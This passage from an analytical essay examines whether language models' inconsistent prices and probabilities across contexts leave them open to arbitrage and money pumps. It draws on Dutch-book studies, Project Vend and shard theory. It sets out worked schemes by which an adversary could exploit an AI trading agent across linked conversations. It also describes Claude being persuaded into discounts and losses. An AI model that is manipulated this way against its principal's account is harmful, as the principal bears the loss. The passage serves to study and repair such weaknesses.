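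Most models favoured one label or position even when both options were the same investment. Adding a third investment that was worse than both of the others also changed how strongly models preferred one of the original two. On a scale where 1 means no change in the odds of choosing one over the other, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.920, meaning the odds changed by a factor of about 1.2. Gemma 4 scored 0.122, a factor of about 15.

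A change in the odds is most likely to reverse a model's choice when the model is close to indifferent. A model that strongly prefers one investment may keep choosing it even after a large change in the odds.

### From an unstable answer to a profitable chain

A model that gives two different prices for the same trade can be open to arbitrage, but is not always. Suppose it values flight X at $400 and flight Y at $340 when it considers them separately, but would pay $20 extra for Y when it compares them at equal prices. An adversary could sell it X for $390, charge it $15 to swap X for Y, and buy Y back for $345, so the user would lose $60.

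The last trade assumes that the model would sell Y for slightly more than it thinks the user would pay. The researchers didn't ask about selling. Cedro and colleagues asked what a model would accept for waiting, but not what it would pay to avoid a wait. If models demand a large enough margin when they sell, their inconsistent prices may be harmless.

An adversary who can keep asking can also exploit random variation in a model's prices. Suppose a model's price for a concert ticket is equally likely to fall anywhere between $90 and $110 in each new conversation, whether it is buying or selling. A customer who gets nine selling prices and nine buying prices can expect the lowest selling price to be $92 and the highest buying price to be $108. Buying at the lower price and selling at the higher one would make about $16 on a ticket. Averaging the model's answers to the same question before quoting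 a price would remove most of this profit, but not the differences caused by wording.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, found that averaging didn't help much. They asked 15 models for the probabilities of various stock returns and calculated the largest profit a bettor could guarantee by betting at those probabilities. One model gave a probability of 0.8167 that a return would land in a certain range. In separate sessions, it gave the lower half of the range 0.4000 and the upper half 0.3833, which add up to only 0.7833. A bettor could buy bets on the two halves, sell one on the whole range, and make about 1.1 cents per dollar staked whatever happened.

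The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer on all five attempts 95% of the time, so its inconsistency was mostly not random. The possible profit rose sharply, in some cases by a factor of ten, when the user made an irrelevant remark, such as mentioning optimism or a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%.

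These are inconsistencies in beliefs, not values, but they show how much the problem depends on separate contexts. When GPT-OSS-120B answered all 14 questions about a stock together, almost all the possible profit disappeared.

In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) explains why inconsistency between contexts might persist. Language models first learn to predict text by authors who believe different things. Suppose half of a model's training text comes from an author who asserts a claim and half from one who denies it, and the two tend to write in different styles. If the first author produces a fraction (1 + ρ)/2 of the text in one style and (1 − ρ)/2 of the text in the other, a perfect predictor will use these fractions as its probabilities for the claim in the two styles.

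With ρ at 0.4, the model gives the claim a probability of 0.7 when the question is in the first author's style and 0.3 when it is in the second's. A bettor can buy a bet on the claim for 30 cents in the second style and sell it for 70 cents in the first, gaining 40 cents whether or not the claim is true. More data of the same kind wouldn't close this gap, because the model already predicts the text perfectly. Style is good evidence about which author wrote a passage, but it gives no evidence about the claim when a user can ask in either style.

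Dragonevskiy compared four small models' answers to yes-or-no questions in Russian with their answers to true-or-false questions in English. The differences would have allowed an average profit of between 2 and 15 cents per dollar. This fits the theory, but the pattern emerged only after the planned test had found little inconsistency within a single format.

All of these profits are calculated. No experimenter gave a model goods and led it through a sequence of trades, as Lichtenstein did with her student. Andrews and Sarkar placed no bets in their own study, but they cite a 2025 paper by Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper, *Dutch Books and Money Pumps*, that proposes ways to repair such weaknesses in language models.

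A real adversary would also have more control over the questions than anyone had in these experiments. Buchanan and Foster presented each pair of investments in both orders and combined the results before checking for circular preferences, whereas an adversary could always put the worse investment where the model is most likely to choose it. For example, if a model holds an investment that returns 10%, the adversary could offer one that returns 9.9%, then one that returns 9.8%. Buchanan and Foster say that position matters only when the investments are exactly the same, and therefore costs nothing, but elsewhere they describe the bias as arising among "nearly identical" options. The smallest difference in return they tested was one percentage point, so they couldn't have detected a series of smaller losses.

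### What connects a model's conversations

A language model usually starts a conversation with no record of its other conversations, unless its developer has given it a memory, and it doesn't own anything. Two conversations with different users about different purchases are therefore unlinked, even if the model uses inconsistent rates in them.

But the model's principal, the person or company it works for, does have money and possessions. If several conversations can spend from the same account, the account links them, and the principal bears any loss.

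GPT-4o's two prices for an hour could cost a user money even if nobody exploits the difference. Suppose the user writes in the first person about one appointment, and another program describes a second appointment in the third person. The model's price for an hour is €2.49 in the first case, so it is likely to accept €3 for an hour's delay. Its price is €5.32 in the second case, so it is likely to refuse €4 for the same delay. Refusing the €3 and accepting the €4 would have earned the user €1 more for the same waiting time. This is narrow bracketing, which a model can't avoid without access to its other conversations.

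An adversary needs only one account and several conversations to exploit such price differences. Suppose a travel company lets its assistant buy and sell passes for the hotel club, and the assistant uses Llama's prices. A customer buys a pass for HK$900 in a conversation that mentions only "club access". In another conversation, they paste in the full description, including the cocktails and breakfast, and sell the pass back for HK$1,800, so the company loses HK$900. The company could prevent this by using a fixed price list or refusing to buy passes back.

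A principal who uses different models can create the same problem even if each model is consistent. Buchanan and Foster found that all twelve of their models disliked risk, but by very different amounts. They described a model's score for an investment with average return μ and standard deviation σ, both in percentage points, as

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where a larger β means a stronger dislike of risk. For Qwen 3 8B, β was 0.0031, and for Ministral 3 8B it was 0.0114.

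Suppose an investor uses both models to manage the same account, which holds an investment with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 20%. A trader offers to swap it for one with an expected return of 11% and a standard deviation of 35%, and Qwen accepts. The trader then offers to swap that for one with an expected return of 4% and a standard deviation of 20%, and Ministral accepts the lower return in exchange for less risk. The investor ends up with the original level of risk and an expected return of 4% instead of 5%. As with the husband and wife who shared their property, each model's preferences can be orderly while their combined trades leave the investor worse off.

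An agent can protect itself from money pumps by looking ahead, keeping to a plan or remembering the options it rejected, but each of these requires some information about its other trades. A model that starts each conversation without memory of earlier ones has no record of what it turned down yesterday or what another copy of it is selling now. Trading at a fixed rate also protects an agent and doesn't require that information, so it is particularly useful to an agent with no memory.

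### A shop run by Claude

Project Vend is the best-known field test of a language model as a trader. In 2025, Anthropic worked with Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, to have its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers, most of whom worked for Anthropic. The shop lost money, according to Anthropic's first report on the project, published in June 2025.

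Several of Claude's mistakes involved prices. When customers asked for cubes of tungsten, a heavy metal, Claude quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost, so it sold many at a loss. Customers also talked it into giving them discount codes, and it gave some items away. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind.

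Anthropic's report doesn't describe any customer running a money pump on the shop. The shop's trades in cubes don't show that Claude valued a cube at two different rates, because Claude seems not to have known that it was selling at a loss. They do resemble Alice's trades in oranges, since the shop paid more for a cube than it charged and its money linked its purchases to its sales. For the second phase of the project, Anthropic used newer models and gave them better tools, including a record of what each item had cost. According to its December 2025 report, the shop had largely stopped losing money, which suggests that poor information caused many of the earlier losses.

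The discounts are harder to classify. Most came from persuasion, and a shop that gives in to persuasion loses money even if nobody trades in a circle. But persuasion can also be a context that changes the rate at which one value is traded for another. When an employee pointed out that nearly all the shop's customers qualified for the staff discount, Claude announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It gave more weight to the shop's profits when discussing policy than when a customer was asking for a favour, although the money came from the same account. Anthropic suspected that training Claude to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to do what customers asked.

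Claude's refusal to profit from the soft drink was a different kind of failure, because Claude missed a gain of about $85 but nobody took anything from it.

### Two views of more capable models

Omohundro predicts that self-improving systems will repair costly inconsistencies. If he is right, language models' rates should become more consistent wherever a shared account links their conversations, but not necessarily elsewhere. The company that loses HK$900 on every club pass has a reason to retrain or replace its assistant, even if the assistant doesn't notice the loss.

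Alternatively, more capable models may be more consistent everywhere because they understand the options better. Some evidence supports this. Mazeika and colleagues found fewer cycles in more capable models, although nobody had run money pumps on them. Andrews and Sarkar found that models with more accurate forecasts tended to be more consistent. In the study by Ford and colleagues, the typical error for hotels was about 19% of the price for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and 36% for the older Llama 3.3 70B.

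But the stronger models were still clearly inconsistent. The two methods of pricing disagreed in 83% of comparisons for GPT-5.5 and 85% for Claude Opus 4.8, but in only 42% for the smaller Qwen 3.6 27B. Qwen's errors were no smaller on average, so its answers may have varied too much for the test to detect as many differences. Greater ability seems to have reduced the size of the inconsistencies more than their number.

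*Shard theory*, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in a 2022 essay about human values, suggests that inconsistency between contexts may be a normal result of learning. A *shard* is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in situations like the ones where rewards shaped it. For example, a baby rewarded with juice may learn to reach for juice it can see long before it has any general plan to get as much juice as possible. On this view, an adult's values developed from many such influences.

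If language models learn in a similar way, training to please users might produce one shard and training to solve business problems another. A friendly customer would activate the first shard and a discussion of profits would activate the second, which would explain why Claude's decisions about discounts change. The exchange rate between profit and a customer's happiness would depend on which shard was more active.

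Shard theory doesn't predict that an agent will stay exploitable. Pope and Turner expect shards to influence planning, and an agent that can see the results of its plans may find a compromise that serves several shards better, as Pia and Max could with a side deal. So both views allow a capable agent to become more consistent across linked contexts. They differ more about unlinked contexts. If capable agents come to have a single set of relative values, their rates should agree there too. But if their values remain a collection of shards, the rates may keep differing as long as nothing makes the shards work against each other.

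The existing measurements aren't enough to decide between these views. They show that models' answers depend on context, as we would expect from shard theory, but there are other explanations. A habit of choosing the first option is hardly a value, and under Dragonevskiy's theorem, different styles lead to different answers without any values at all. The measurements also don't show what happens when the contexts become linked, because the models never faced the consequences of their earlier answers.

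A better experiment would give a model the same goods in three contexts, connect two of them through one account, and train it on the account's profits. Under both views, its rates in the connected contexts should move closer together, so the most important result is its rate in the third. If that rate also changed to match the others, the model would have learned something more general than how to protect the account, as people did when they stopped reversing their preferences about bets that nobody would trade.

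Dragonevskiy ran a related experiment on beliefs, using a language model that is tiny by current standards (1.5 billion parameters). Training penalised the model for the profit that a simulated trader could make from its answers. The average profit from asking the same question in two formats was 4 cents per dollar, compared with about 12 for models trained only to answer factual questions, and the model was no less accurate. It also became more consistent about a type of logical relationship that the trader hadn't exploited.

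In an earlier version of the experiment, which had no added reward for accurate probabilities, two of the four training runs went wrong. Some models became consistent by giving every claim a probability of about one half, and others by giving confident answers that agreed with one another but had little to do with the truth. The trader could no longer make much money from these models, but their answers were useless.
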